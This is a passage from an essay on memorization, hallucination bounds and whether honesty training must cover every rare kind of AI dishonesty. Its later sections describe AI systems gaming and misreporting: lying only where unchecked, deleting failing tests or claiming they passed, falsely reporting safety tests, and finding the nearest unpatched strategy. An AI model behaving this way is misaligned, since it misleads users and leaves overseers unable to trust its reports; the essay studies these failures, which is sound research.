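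This kind of privacy does not prevent a model from memorizing text that appears many times. Google's own test found no memorized passages among roughly a million samples drawn evenly from the training data. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, instead tested passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. Given the first half of each passage, VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them word for word, compared with 10.9 per cent for Gemma 2 2B. This is consistent with the privacy guarantee, which counts every copy as a separate sequence.

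### When memorizing does harm

Feldman's argument for fitting doubtful labels does not apply to classes with enough examples to show which labels are wrong. Becker and colleagues tested this situation by randomizing a tenth of the ImageNet labels. With their penalty, the network matched fewer of the wrong training labels, still matched the correct ones at a high rate, and was more accurate on the test set.

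Memorization can also do harm when every label is correct. Bayat and colleagues (2024), cited by Becker and colleagues, argue that it can stop a model from learning the real pattern in its data. Suppose 95 per cent of the cows in a training set stand on grass, while the rest of the cows and all the camels stand on sand. A network can label animals by the ground and memorize the few cows on sand as exceptions. Its training error is then zero, so training does not push it to learn what a cow looks like. It will label most new cows on sand as camels.

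If the network could not memorize the exceptions, it would keep making errors on them, and those errors might push it to use the animal's shape. But it might also continue to misclassify those cows, as the penalized network did with small classes on ImageNet-LT. Blocking memorization helps here only if the network can find a better feature.

Even when memorizing atypical examples improves accuracy, it may make models easier to fool with small deliberate changes to an image, as Li and colleagues conclude from their survey. In line with this, Becker and colleagues' penalty raised accuracy under one standard attack from 16.6 to 18.0 per cent. Li and colleagues also criticize methods that suppress all memorization alike, because these discard useful atypical examples along with the noise.

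### Removing memorization from a trained model

Another way to block memorization is to train a model normally and then remove the parts of its weights that it uses for memorized material. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues did this with OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025).

Merullo and colleagues identified those parts by *curvature*, which is how sharply the model's error rises when its weights move in a given direction. For a single memorized passage, the error rises sharply in some directions. Different passages depend on different directions, so each of these looks nearly flat when averaged over a large body of text, while directions that many inputs use stay curved. They removed the flattest components from three of the model's layers and measured how much of its original performance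 it kept.

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell much more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78 per cent for naming a company's chief executive, one of the rarest types of fact tested, but hardly changed for naming a country's largest city. The frequency ranking is approximate because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.

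This is the clearest separation of memorized facts from reasoning in a language model, but the arithmetic result complicates it. Arithmetic follows rules, yet the edit reduced arithmetic performance more than factual recall. In one word problem, the edited model repeated the original reasoning exactly, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model either memorized sums or relies on narrow machinery for precise calculation. If the second explanation is right, the edit removes machinery that few inputs use, whether or not it holds anything memorized. The experiment also shows only what this model relies on after ordinary training. A model that could not memorize during training might have learned to do the same tasks differently.

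The same edit improved an image classifier that had memorized wrong labels. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with a tenth of the labels randomized. The model gave the wrong training label for 81.6 per cent of the mislabeled photographs before the edit and 3.5 per cent after it. The share of these photographs it labeled correctly rose from 10.5 to 66.5 per cent, and accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. So the network had learned features that could classify most of the mislabeled photographs correctly, but the memorized labels overrode them.

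### What decides whether memorizing helps

A simple calculation explains most of these differences. Suppose a memorized label determines the model's answer for its whole group. Memorizing then changes accuracy on that group by p − a, where p is the probability that the label is right and a is the model's accuracy on the group when it relies on the rest of the data.

For the CIFAR-100 photographs that depended on single training images, a, the accuracy from the rest of the data, was about 45 per cent. If 95 per cent of the labels are right, memorizing them can add as much as 50 points. If a is 95 per cent and a tenth of the labels are wrong, memorizing loses 5 points. Label noise lowers p, while more examples per group and better features raise a. The formula leaves out side effects. In the case of the cows on sand, memorizing the exceptions keeps a low because it removes the pressure to learn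 a better feature.

The evidence on noise is the strongest, since both the penalty and the weight edit improved accuracy when Becker and colleagues and Merullo and colleagues planted wrong labels. The best evidence on the number of examples comes from the ImageNet subsets, where only the amount of data changed. How much features help depends on what the model has to learn. With features from ordinary photographs, private training on X-rays came within a point of normal training, because diseased lungs share visible patterns. But the capital of an invented country can't be inferred from anything else the model has learned, so the value of a stays near zero for such a fact, however good the features are.

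## Rare facts in language models

An obscure person's birthday is about the closest thing in real data to the coin-flip labels in Feldman's theory. Nothing else in the data predicts it, so a model that never saw the date can only guess, with about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts arbitrary. For systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, a model can learn a rule that gives the right answer.

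Models often guess when they don't know a rare fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Plausible false statements like these are called *hallucinations*. They are arguably dishonest as well as false, because the model implied that it knew the date when it had good reason to think it didn't.

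### Estimating what the data left out

We can estimate how much is missing from a training set from the facts that appear in it only once. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once to estimate the probability that the next draw is something never seen.

Suppose a sample contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays:

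| Times each person appears | People | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 10 | 60 | 600 |

If 1,000 statements cover 360 people, and 200 of those people appear only once, a statement removed at random has a 20 per cent chance of being about someone who appears in none of the other 999. If the statements are independent draws, the removed statement is equivalent to a new one, so the next statement also has about a 20 per cent chance of being about someone new. The estimate divides the 200 by the number of statements, not by the 360 people, which would give 56 per cent.

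The algebra is short. A person with frequency p appears exactly once in n draws with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing over people and dividing by n gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons}]}{n}\;=\;\sum_x p_x(1-p_x)^{n-1}$$

Each term on the right is also the probability that n − 1 draws miss person x and the next draw is person x. The expected share of singletons in n draws therefore equals the expected probability of drawing something new after n − 1 draws, whatever the frequencies are. In the earlier coin-flip example, about 684 of 1,000 training examples were singletons, and 68 per cent of new data came from groups with no example. When the share of singletons in a single sample is used to estimate the probability of something new, the typical error shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

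### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala turn this estimate into a lower bound on hallucination. They assume that a *base model*, one trained only to predict text, is *calibrated*. This means that the statements the model produces with a given probability also appear in real text with that probability, on average. Training pushes a base model towards calibration because, if a group of statements had too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would improve the model's predictions.

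In the birthday sample, about 20 per cent of real statements concern people who are not in the model's training data. A calibrated model must therefore give at least about 20 per cent of its probability to statements absent from that data. It has no way to distinguish the true ones, and only one date in 365 is right for each person, so nearly all of that 20 per cent goes to false statements.

For 99 per cent confidence, the full bound is

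$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\text{singleton share}\;-\;\text{miscalibration}\;-\;\frac{300\times\text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}}\;-\;\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

This version of the bound is not useful for birthdays. Each true birthday has only 364 false alternatives, so the third term alone subtracts 82 percentage points. The bound suits facts with vastly more false versions than true ones, such as who ate what, where and when.

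The 2025 paper fixes this, and also allows for prompts and for the answer "I don't know". Its proof uses the language model as a classifier that accepts an answer if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The classifier is tested on a mix of half true answers and half random false ones. Apart from small corrections, the model's rate of false statements is at least twice the classifier's error rate. If nothing distinguishes true answers from false ones for a fifth of the birthdays, the classifier gets half of that fifth wrong, or 10 per cent overall, so the model makes false statements at least 20 per cent of the time.

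For arbitrary facts with N training examples, the result is

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;\text{singleton share}\;-\;\frac{2}{\text{false answers per question}}\;-\;\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}\;-\;\delta$$

where δ measures miscalibration. With 100 million birthday examples, a fifth of them singletons, a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 18 per cent of the time. Kalai and colleagues also give a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is barely above the singleton share, so the bound is close to the best possible.

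A model can avoid hallucinating despite the bound by always answering "I don't know", but it would be badly calibrated, because real text usually contains an answer. A calibrated base model abstains only about as often as the writers of its training text did. Later training can make it abstain more, but makes it less calibrated.

### Assumptions and tests of the bound

Both versions assume that the training examples are all true and drawn independently from one source. Real data contain errors, which should only make a model produce more false statements. More importantly, both versions assume that the data provide no evidence about which unseen statements are true. That assumption fails when, for example, someone eats the same lunch every day, because a model can learn the pattern and fill in the days it didn't see.

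Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the 2023 bound also requires every unseen statement to have the same expected frequency. Otherwise, one of the subtracted terms grows with the number of training documents until the bound allows a hallucination rate of zero. For birthdays, that would take only a few hundred documents. They replace calibration with a simpler condition based on how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. Any model that gives these statements substantial probability will very likely produce falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated, and more data alone does not prevent this. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also makes fewer new statements.

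In this framework, a statement counts as true only if it can appear in the source of the documents. A correct inference that no document would state therefore counts as a hallucination. This makes little difference for birthdays, but it would lead to overcounting hallucinations for facts a model could work out.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with simple models that predict each item in a film record from the item before it. As the share of singletons in the 10,000 training records rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. The hallucination rate stayed below the singleton share because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts from that share, also rose.

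They also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some of the training examples, sometimes as few as 5 per cent. This moved probability towards facts the model had learned well and cut hallucination by up to 40 per cent without reducing accuracy. In experiments that included fine-tuned language models, the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. The models produced fewer falsehoods without learning any new facts.

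The bound covers only facts that appear once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala note that references to books and articles usually appear several times, in catalogues and on authors' own pages, so the bound doesn't imply that models will invent them. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. One possible cause Kalai and Vempala mention is that models don't have room to store everything in their training data.

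### How often a model must see a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) provide early evidence on repetition in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and more than 55 per cent when there were 10,000. Only a third of the 300 documents they checked contained enough information to answer the question, so 10 such documents may state the fact only about three times.

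People given the source text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a smaller model without the documents relevant to selected questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and hardly changed on those with few, which the model had mostly got wrong anyway. From the trend in accuracy as models grew, they estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on rare facts.

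Later models have done much better than that estimate suggested, at least on facts from Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to where the fact appears, and as recalled if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in 2025, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but when they didn't write out any reasoning first, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them.

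Rarity affected recall far more than storage. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro compare facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages:

| | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Gain in recall from reasoning | 20.1 points | 11.3 points |

A wrong answer about a rare fact doesn't always mean that the model never learned it. However, a little-read Wikipedia page is not a singleton, because copies of Wikipedia are all over the web and developers often train on it more than once. Its facts may have appeared many times in the training data.

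Recall of more obscure facts still depends heavily on model size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on questions at seven levels of obscurity. Among 93 open models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of parameter count. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although reasoning ability per parameter has improved quickly. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

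Li dropped any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which probably makes the link with size look tighter than it is. But this selection shouldn't hide an improvement over time at a given size. A better training method can teach a reasoning skill with fewer parameters, but it can't reduce the amount of information in an arbitrary fact.

The effect of popularity also varies between models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) found that DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy rose steadily with a subject's popularity, from 37 per cent of statements correct for obscure subjects to 48 per cent for the best-known ones. Not every model it tested showed the same pattern.

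Letting a model look facts up helps because it can find and read the answer instead of having to store it. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models three paragraphs from a Wikipedia search, the models no longer did badly on questions about rare facts. But the search has to find the right page. According to *With Argus Eyes* (2026), search systems that compare learned representations of questions and documents work best for common subjects seen in training, so they also do worse on rare ones.

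Newer systems are still much less accurate about obscure subjects. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about images by searching a collection of documents. It was right 74 per cent of the time about the most-viewed subjects and 41 per cent about the least-viewed. In 26 per cent of 1,200 failures, the collection didn't include the subject, and in another 12 per cent the search didn't find it. When a search fails, the model must still either guess or say that it doesn't know.

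### How much fits

To measure how much a model can store, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. The method has four steps:

1. Generate sequences of 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities. A token takes 11 bits to specify, so a sequence takes 704.
2. Train a model on a set of these sequences.
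3. Calculate how many bits it would take to write down the whole set using the model's predictions. The saving compared with 704 bits per sequence is what the model has memorized.
4. Repeat with larger sets until the saving stops growing. The largest saving is the model's capacity.

A model with 6.86 million parameters reached a capacity of about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 complete sequences. Across models with up to about 20 million parameters, capacity was roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised average capacity only slightly, from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

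The number of bits a model can store per parameter depends on what it stores and how it is trained. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used Morris and colleagues' method with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. Both papers, like Morris and colleagues' work, found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

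Once random training data exceed a model's capacity, the total it memorizes stays flat, so it keeps less of each sequence on average. When models were trained on real text, their predictions on new text got worse as the training data approached capacity, then improved rapidly once the data exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with no room for individual examples has to store what they have in common, and that this lets it generalize.

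Birthdays follow no shared pattern, so a model must store each one separately, and a model that is already full can't keep them all. But capacity probably isn't the main obstacle. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter, the birthdays of 8 billion people would fit in about 34 billion parameters, ignoring the extra information needed to tell apart people with the same name. The largest models have many times that number of parameters, although they must store other knowledge too. The 2-bit figure also assumes that the model sees each fact 1,000 times during training, and most people's birthdays appear in the training data a few times at most.

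### Learning to say "I don't know"

A language model needs to see each person's birthday to learn it, but it might learn to admit ignorance without an example for every fact it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it has a database of answers, a calculator, and a rule to say "I don't know" to everything else. Adding one person's birthday to the database doesn't help with anyone else's, but the rule covers everyone who isn't in it. A language model could follow a similar rule if it had some internal sign that it doesn't know an answer, and if that sign were much the same for different kinds of facts, such as birthdays and chemical formulas.

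Such a sign seems to exist for rare facts. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divided a model's false answers into two kinds. The first kind draws on real associations with the subject, and inside the model these answers look much like correct recall. The second kind has little connection to anything the model has learned about the subject, and the model's internal representation of the subject is weaker. For the least popular subjects, 1 per cent of all answers were errors of the first kind and 94 per cent were errors of the second. For the most popular subjects, the shares were 14 and 34 per cent. The sign is therefore most useful for obscure subjects and would miss many of the errors about popular ones.

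Even when a model has some sign that it doesn't know an answer, most tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has the higher expected score.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question, with one point for a correct answer, none for abstaining, and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for an error. At a threshold of 90 per cent, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should abstain. The same instruction works for any subject.

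Experiments on whether training to abstain carries over to new subjects have given mixed results. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained two small models on questions about when things happened, then tested them on questions unrelated to time. After training on example answers, both models correctly abstained more often on the new questions. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it examples, made the models overconfident. The paper concludes that abstention is hard to generalize to unfamiliar kinds of question.

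*Abstain-R1* (2026) reported more encouraging results with reinforcement learning. The trained model improved at abstaining in most of the subject areas tested, including some outside its training, but it still hardly ever abstained on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The results may differ because the two papers used different rewards, so reinforcement learning itself does not seem to be the problem.

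Even the weaker of these results differs from what happens with birthdays, where training on one person's date doesn't help a model learn another's. But the habit of abstaining carries over only partly and doesn't always last. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained to abstain struggled to do so in new domains, and later fine-tuning eroded the ability.

Part of the difficulty may be that there are several reasons to abstain. The model may not have learned the fact, nobody may know it, or the question may rest on a false premise or leave out something essential. An internal sign of weak recall would help in the first case but not necessarily in the others. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests many such situations together and finds that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. *PhantomBench* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether behaviour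 on unanswerable questions like these predicts how models handle rare but real things.

The opposite error is possible too. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trained a model with prompts that stated the reward for abstaining, much as Kalai and colleagues propose. The model learned to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions and to answerable ones that were too hard for it, such as difficult mathematics. A benchmark of unanswerable questions counts abstaining on the second kind as a mistake, but "I don't know" is the honest answer if the model can't solve the problem.

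## The argument from rare subpopulations to rare dishonest behaviour

If rare dishonesty is like people's birthdays, which a model has to learn one at a time, developers have a long job ahead of them. The argument that it is has four premises:

1. The situations that lead a model to be dishonest fall into many kinds, most of them rare.
2. Correcting the model in one kind of situation doesn't change what it does in another.
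3. A corrected example fixes the model's behaviour throughout its own kind.
4. The trainer sees only a sample of the model's dishonest outputs.

If all four hold, the model stays dishonest in every kind of situation missing from the sample. Honesty training would then need *case-by-case coverage*, with at least one example of every kind.

Nobody appears to have published this argument in full. It is an analogy that combines Feldman's theorem with separate claims about how AI training fails. The closest informal version is *Whack-a-mole*, a LessWrong post about models that behave well only on tasks that resemble training. When developers train such a model on a new kind of task, it might learn only that this task also counts as training, and keep its old tendencies everywhere else. Developers would then have to retrain it whenever its work changed even slightly. *Whack-a-mole* presents this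 as plausible, but says it is hard to know how likely such a model is to arise without being built deliberately.

Other work supports parts of the argument. In the OpenAI paper *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues say that it becomes harder to train a model for every scenario it will meet as people use AI more widely. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training tends to overfit to the patterns it covers because it uses far less data than a model's general training. Both papers claim that corrections carry over imperfectly, which is weaker than claiming that they don't carry over at all.

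The argument also depends on what counts as a kind. If a kind is as narrow as "invented a citation in a summary about cardiology", one correction probably fixes the rest of that kind, but it probably also reduces invented citations about cancer. If a kind is broader, such as "invented a source", a correction is less likely to spread to other kinds, but it is also less likely to fix the whole kind. The argument works only if correcting one example fixes its whole kind and leaves other kinds unchanged, and a tester's categories may not divide behaviour that way.

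### How much dishonesty nobody has flagged

Suppose testers flag 2,000 dishonest outputs and sort them into kinds, and 300 of the outputs are the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate is then that about 15 per cent (300/2,000) of the model's dishonest outputs belong to kinds that nobody has flagged. If 1 per cent of the model's outputs are dishonest, the unflagged kinds account for about 0.15 per cent of all its outputs, or 1.5 million in every billion.

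Kalai and colleagues quote a guarantee for this estimate that holds whatever the frequencies are. For 2,000 outputs, the true share is within about 11 percentage points of the estimate with 95 per cent confidence, so between 4 and 26 per cent. This range is cautious, since the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of only about 1 percentage point if 100 kinds appear exactly twice.

One correction per kind may not be enough. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the Good–Turing method to estimate how often a deployed system will face situations for which it has too little data, not only those for which it has none. In the example, the kinds flagged exactly once account for roughly another 10 per cent of the dishonesty (2 × 100/2,000). If a model needs two corrections to fix a kind, the share left uncorrected is about 25 per cent.

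All these figures assume that the flagged outputs are independent draws from the same source as the dishonesty we care about. Testers who keep retrying a prompt that worked produce repeats, which makes the estimate too low. Honest outputs that testers flag by mistake are probably mostly one-offs, which makes the estimate too high. Once the developers retrain the model, or different people start using it, the old sample no longer describes its behaviour.

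The error is larger when detectors miss some kinds of dishonesty altogether. Suppose testers lack the knowledge to recognize the kinds that make up 30 per cent of the model's dishonesty. The estimate then covers only the other 70 per cent. The true share in unflagged kinds is the missed 30 per cent plus 15 per cent of the 70, or about 40 per cent in total, but testers cannot tell this from the sample.

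The estimate also depends on how finely the testers sort outputs into kinds. If 200 of the 300 lone outputs really belonged to kinds that testers had already flagged several times, the estimate would fall from 15 to 5 per cent. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied the Good–Turing estimate to items grouped by shared words. Paraphrases stayed in separate groups, which raised the number of singletons, so the paper treats its figures as upper bounds.

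Testers can't tell from a single estimate how much further testing would help. If the kinds follow a Zipf distribution, a 15 per cent share after 2,000 flagged outputs implies about 1,200 kinds, and the share would fall to about 4 per cent after 8,000 flagged outputs. But there may be infinitely many kinds. If the i-th kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.34, the share is also 15 per cent after 2,000 outputs, but still about 11 per cent after 8,000. Testers could distinguish the two cases by recalculating the share as flagged outputs accumulate.

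### Whether other cases predict the honest answer

The argument depends most on its weakest premise, that corrections don't carry over. Feldman's theorem doesn't support this premise, since memorizing is necessary there only if the rest of the data fails to predict a rare group's label. In honesty training, the better answer is the honest one in every example, so a learner that has seen a few hundred examples has good reason to expect that honesty is also right in the next kind of situation. If so, it loses almost nothing by not memorizing. In the flagged-output example, if corrections also remove 90 per cent of the dishonesty in unflagged kinds, 1.5 per cent of the original dishonesty survives instead of 15 per cent.

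Good behaviour does not seem to be a single trait, though. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment tests covering honesty, robustness and other qualities. The average rank correlation between two tests was 0.107, compared with about −0.02 to 0.03 by chance. So a model that does well on one test is only slightly more likely to do well on another. One common factor explained 28 per cent of the variation, compared with 15 to 21 per cent by chance.

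This is indirect evidence, because a comparison of finished models doesn't measure how training on one kind of case affects another. In the same paper's training experiments, rewarding good behaviour in one domain improved it in others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found that a few corrections carried over between domains, but limits this claim to one type of misbehaviour.

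A better reason for doubt is that the corrections fit more than one rule. A model could learn to be honest always, or only where someone is likely to check, and both rules give the right answer in all 2,000 cases. The rules differ only where a check is unlikely, and the training data contain few or no such cases because testers could only correct what they checked.

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that alignment training selects for this kind of conditional compliance. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more generally that finite feedback can't guarantee that a model learns the intended objective. Something similar has happened in at least one experiment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a version of GPT-4o that had learned bad behaviour from insecure code received 10,000 corrective examples. It then looked aligned on standard tests, but still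 misbehaved substantially on two of eight questions when its instructions resembled the original coding task.

This is a serious problem, but it differs from the one in Feldman's theorem, which applies when new data come from the same source as the training data. Unchecked cases differ systematically from checked ones. The two problems also require different numbers of examples. If each group's label is set by a coin flip, 1,000 unseen groups need 1,000 examples. But if a model could have learned only one of two rules, a single reliable example of honesty where no check was likely rules out the narrower rule everywhere.

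The model could also keep the narrow rule and add an exception for that one example, the failure *Whack-a-mole* describes. But every further correction adds another exception, and eventually "always be honest" is a much simpler way to fit all the corrections. Whether training would arrive at the simpler rule is an empirical question.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, provides mathematics that fits the two-rule case. Two possible worlds differ only in which action is better in a rare set of situations, which makes up a share α of the total. The learner asks a rater to compare actions. Outside the rare set, the rater's answers are coin flips, and inside it they favour the better action with probability ½ + ε. (As printed, the answers favour the worse action in one of the two worlds. Both worlds would then produce identical answers and no learner could tell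 them apart. The results follow if the answers favour the better action in both.) After n comparisons, any learner's expected loss in the less favourable world is at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa},\qquad \kappa=4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{artanh}(2\varepsilon)$$

where γ is the loss from acting as if the other world were the real one.

Suppose the rare set covers 1 situation in 10,000 and raters are right 90 per cent of the time within it. After 2,000 comparisons, the expected loss is still at least 18 per cent of γ, mainly because there is an 82 per cent chance that none of the comparisons came from the rare set. If something flags the situations in the set, about 15 comparisons there are enough to reduce the loss to 1 per cent of γ. Finding 15 such situations by random sampling would take around 150,000 draws. So in this model the hard part is finding the rare situations. Correcting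 them takes few comparisons, because a single unknown determines the answer for the whole set.

Even a model that has learned to be honest everywhere must recognize which cases count as dishonest. An invented citation is easy to classify. A summary that leaves out an awkward result is harder, and so is a claim to have "checked" a document after reading half of it. Here the model must judge whether the particular omission misleads, and the corrections it received in other cases may be a poor guide. With plain false statements, the model has an advantage over an image classifier, because whether a statement is dishonest depends on what the model has reason to regard as false, and it may already have that information.

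Suppose a tenth of the unflagged dishonesty consists of doubtful cases like the summary, and corrections remove half of the doubtful cases and 95 per cent of the rest. About 1.4 per cent of the original dishonesty then survives, and just over half of what survives is doubtful cases.

### Patches and the nearest lie they miss

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, offered a different reason why correcting caught cases might fail. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI whose goal is to make people happy. It plans to give them heroin, so the programmers penalize that. The AI switches to cocaine, and then to a new drug that isn't on the programmers' list. When they penalize the AI for forcing any drug on people, it plans to build a separate machine to administer the heroin, then to pay humans to do it, and then to advertise the drug. The patches don't remove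 whatever made heroin attractive, so the AI keeps finding the most similar option they don't cover.

Yudkowsky expects this only when the AI is searching for ways to satisfy some criterion, there are too many similar options for anyone to list, and the programmers can't specify exactly what they value. A ban on the centre square in noughts and crosses would hold, because we can check every other square.

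Honesty training could meet these conditions if the reward still favours looking successful. Suppose a coding model loses reward for claiming that failed tests passed. It might instead say that the tests "should" pass, or delete the failing tests and accurately report that the rest pass. The 15 per cent estimate would then be too low as a forecast, because it describes the model before correction. If a fifth of the corrected dishonesty moves into kinds that nobody has flagged, unflagged dishonesty rises to 32 per cent of the original total (15 + 0.2 × 85).

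Yudkowsky also doubts that labelled examples would solve the problem. "Poisonous" is one word, but it describes an extremely complicated set of molecules, and he thinks what people value is just as complicated. A set of examples of what not to do is therefore unlikely to cover every way options can differ. This is close to the premise that corrections don't carry over, but it concerns an AI that lacks the relevant concept. Yudkowsky accepts that a single instruction to avoid low-value options would be enough if the AI had a complete concept of them. Language models learn a great deal from their training text about what people consider honest, so this condition is probably easier to meet for honesty than for human values in general.

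In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that a system built to maximize one thing, minus ad hoc penalties, looks "totally doomed" and that people are unlikely to build one. He took the argument as a case against such designs rather than a problem for AI in general. Yudkowsky suspected that they really disagreed about whether advanced systems will end up maximizing something anyway. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* suggests that an AI could learn from the patches what its programmers object to and write a more general patch itself. That would work only if corrections do carry over, which is the premise already in dispute.

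### Harm, search and sampling

Feldman's theorem is about average error, so each group matters only in proportion to its frequency. But rare lies vary widely in how much harm they do. A lie that occurs once in a hundred million outputs hardly affects the average, but it might be a false report that a safety test passed. In this respect, the case for covering rare kinds of dishonesty is stronger than the theorem suggests.

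Even ordinary harms add up when a model has many users. In an interview that Qureshi wrote up, the alignment researcher Owain Evans imagines a billion people using ChatGPT every month, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of seriously misaligned behaviour. If that chance applies to each person, about a million people encounter such behaviour every month.

However, trainers can search for rare cases, whereas Feldman's learner has to take whatever examples it gets. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test query was to produce a given bad behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries. This let them forecast which behaviours would appear among up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, so that a developer could fix those behaviours before release.

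A model may also give a rare bad answer to a common question that it almost always answers safely. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models through Efficient Diverse Response Sampling* (2026) searches for such failures by sampling many varied answers to the same question. Developers can then use these failures as training data.

Another option is to make the training situations more varied. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes adding new types of decision, such as whether to evade human control, and new contexts for them. It warns that this could backfire if the training amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system.

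A deliberate search finds failures faster, but it makes the Good–Turing estimate invalid because the flagged outputs are no longer a random sample. Testers who want both need a separate random sample for the estimate. A search also can't find dishonesty the testers wouldn't recognize. And there may be far too much to search. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* found that attack techniques that fail individually against a model can succeed in combination, and forty techniques form 780 pairs.

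Rare dishonesty is harder to correct with reinforcement learning, for a reason the theorem does not cover. A written example can show the model a better answer in any situation, but reinforcement learning can only penalize lies the model tells during training. Suppose a model lies once in 100,000 attempts at some kind of task, and training includes 1,000 attempts. The chance that a lie appears in training is about 1 per cent, while a billion attempts after release would include about 10,000 lies.

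*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a related problem called sparse reward, in which a system gets feedback only when it reaches some goal, which happens rarely. If a model almost never gives the honest answer in some situation, training can rarely reward that answer. Penalizing the usual lie may then just lead the model to tell a different one.

### When occasional lies are tolerable

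Even if every kind of lie needed its own correction, that might be acceptable where no single lie does much harm. Christiano's post *Low stakes alignment* (2021) defines a situation as low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Developers then don't have to anticipate rare cases, because they can train on the decisions that arise and keep retraining as new ones appear. A new kind of lie does only a little damage before an update removes it.

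Christiano's formal goal is a total loss, compared with an aligned model, of order ρk√T, where ρ is the largest loss any one decision can cause, k is the number of decisions that pass before the model has trained on a given one, and T is the total number of decisions. The average loss per decision therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. If ρ is 1 and k is 100, and we ignore constants, the average loss is 0.1 over the first million decisions and 0.01 over the first hundred million.

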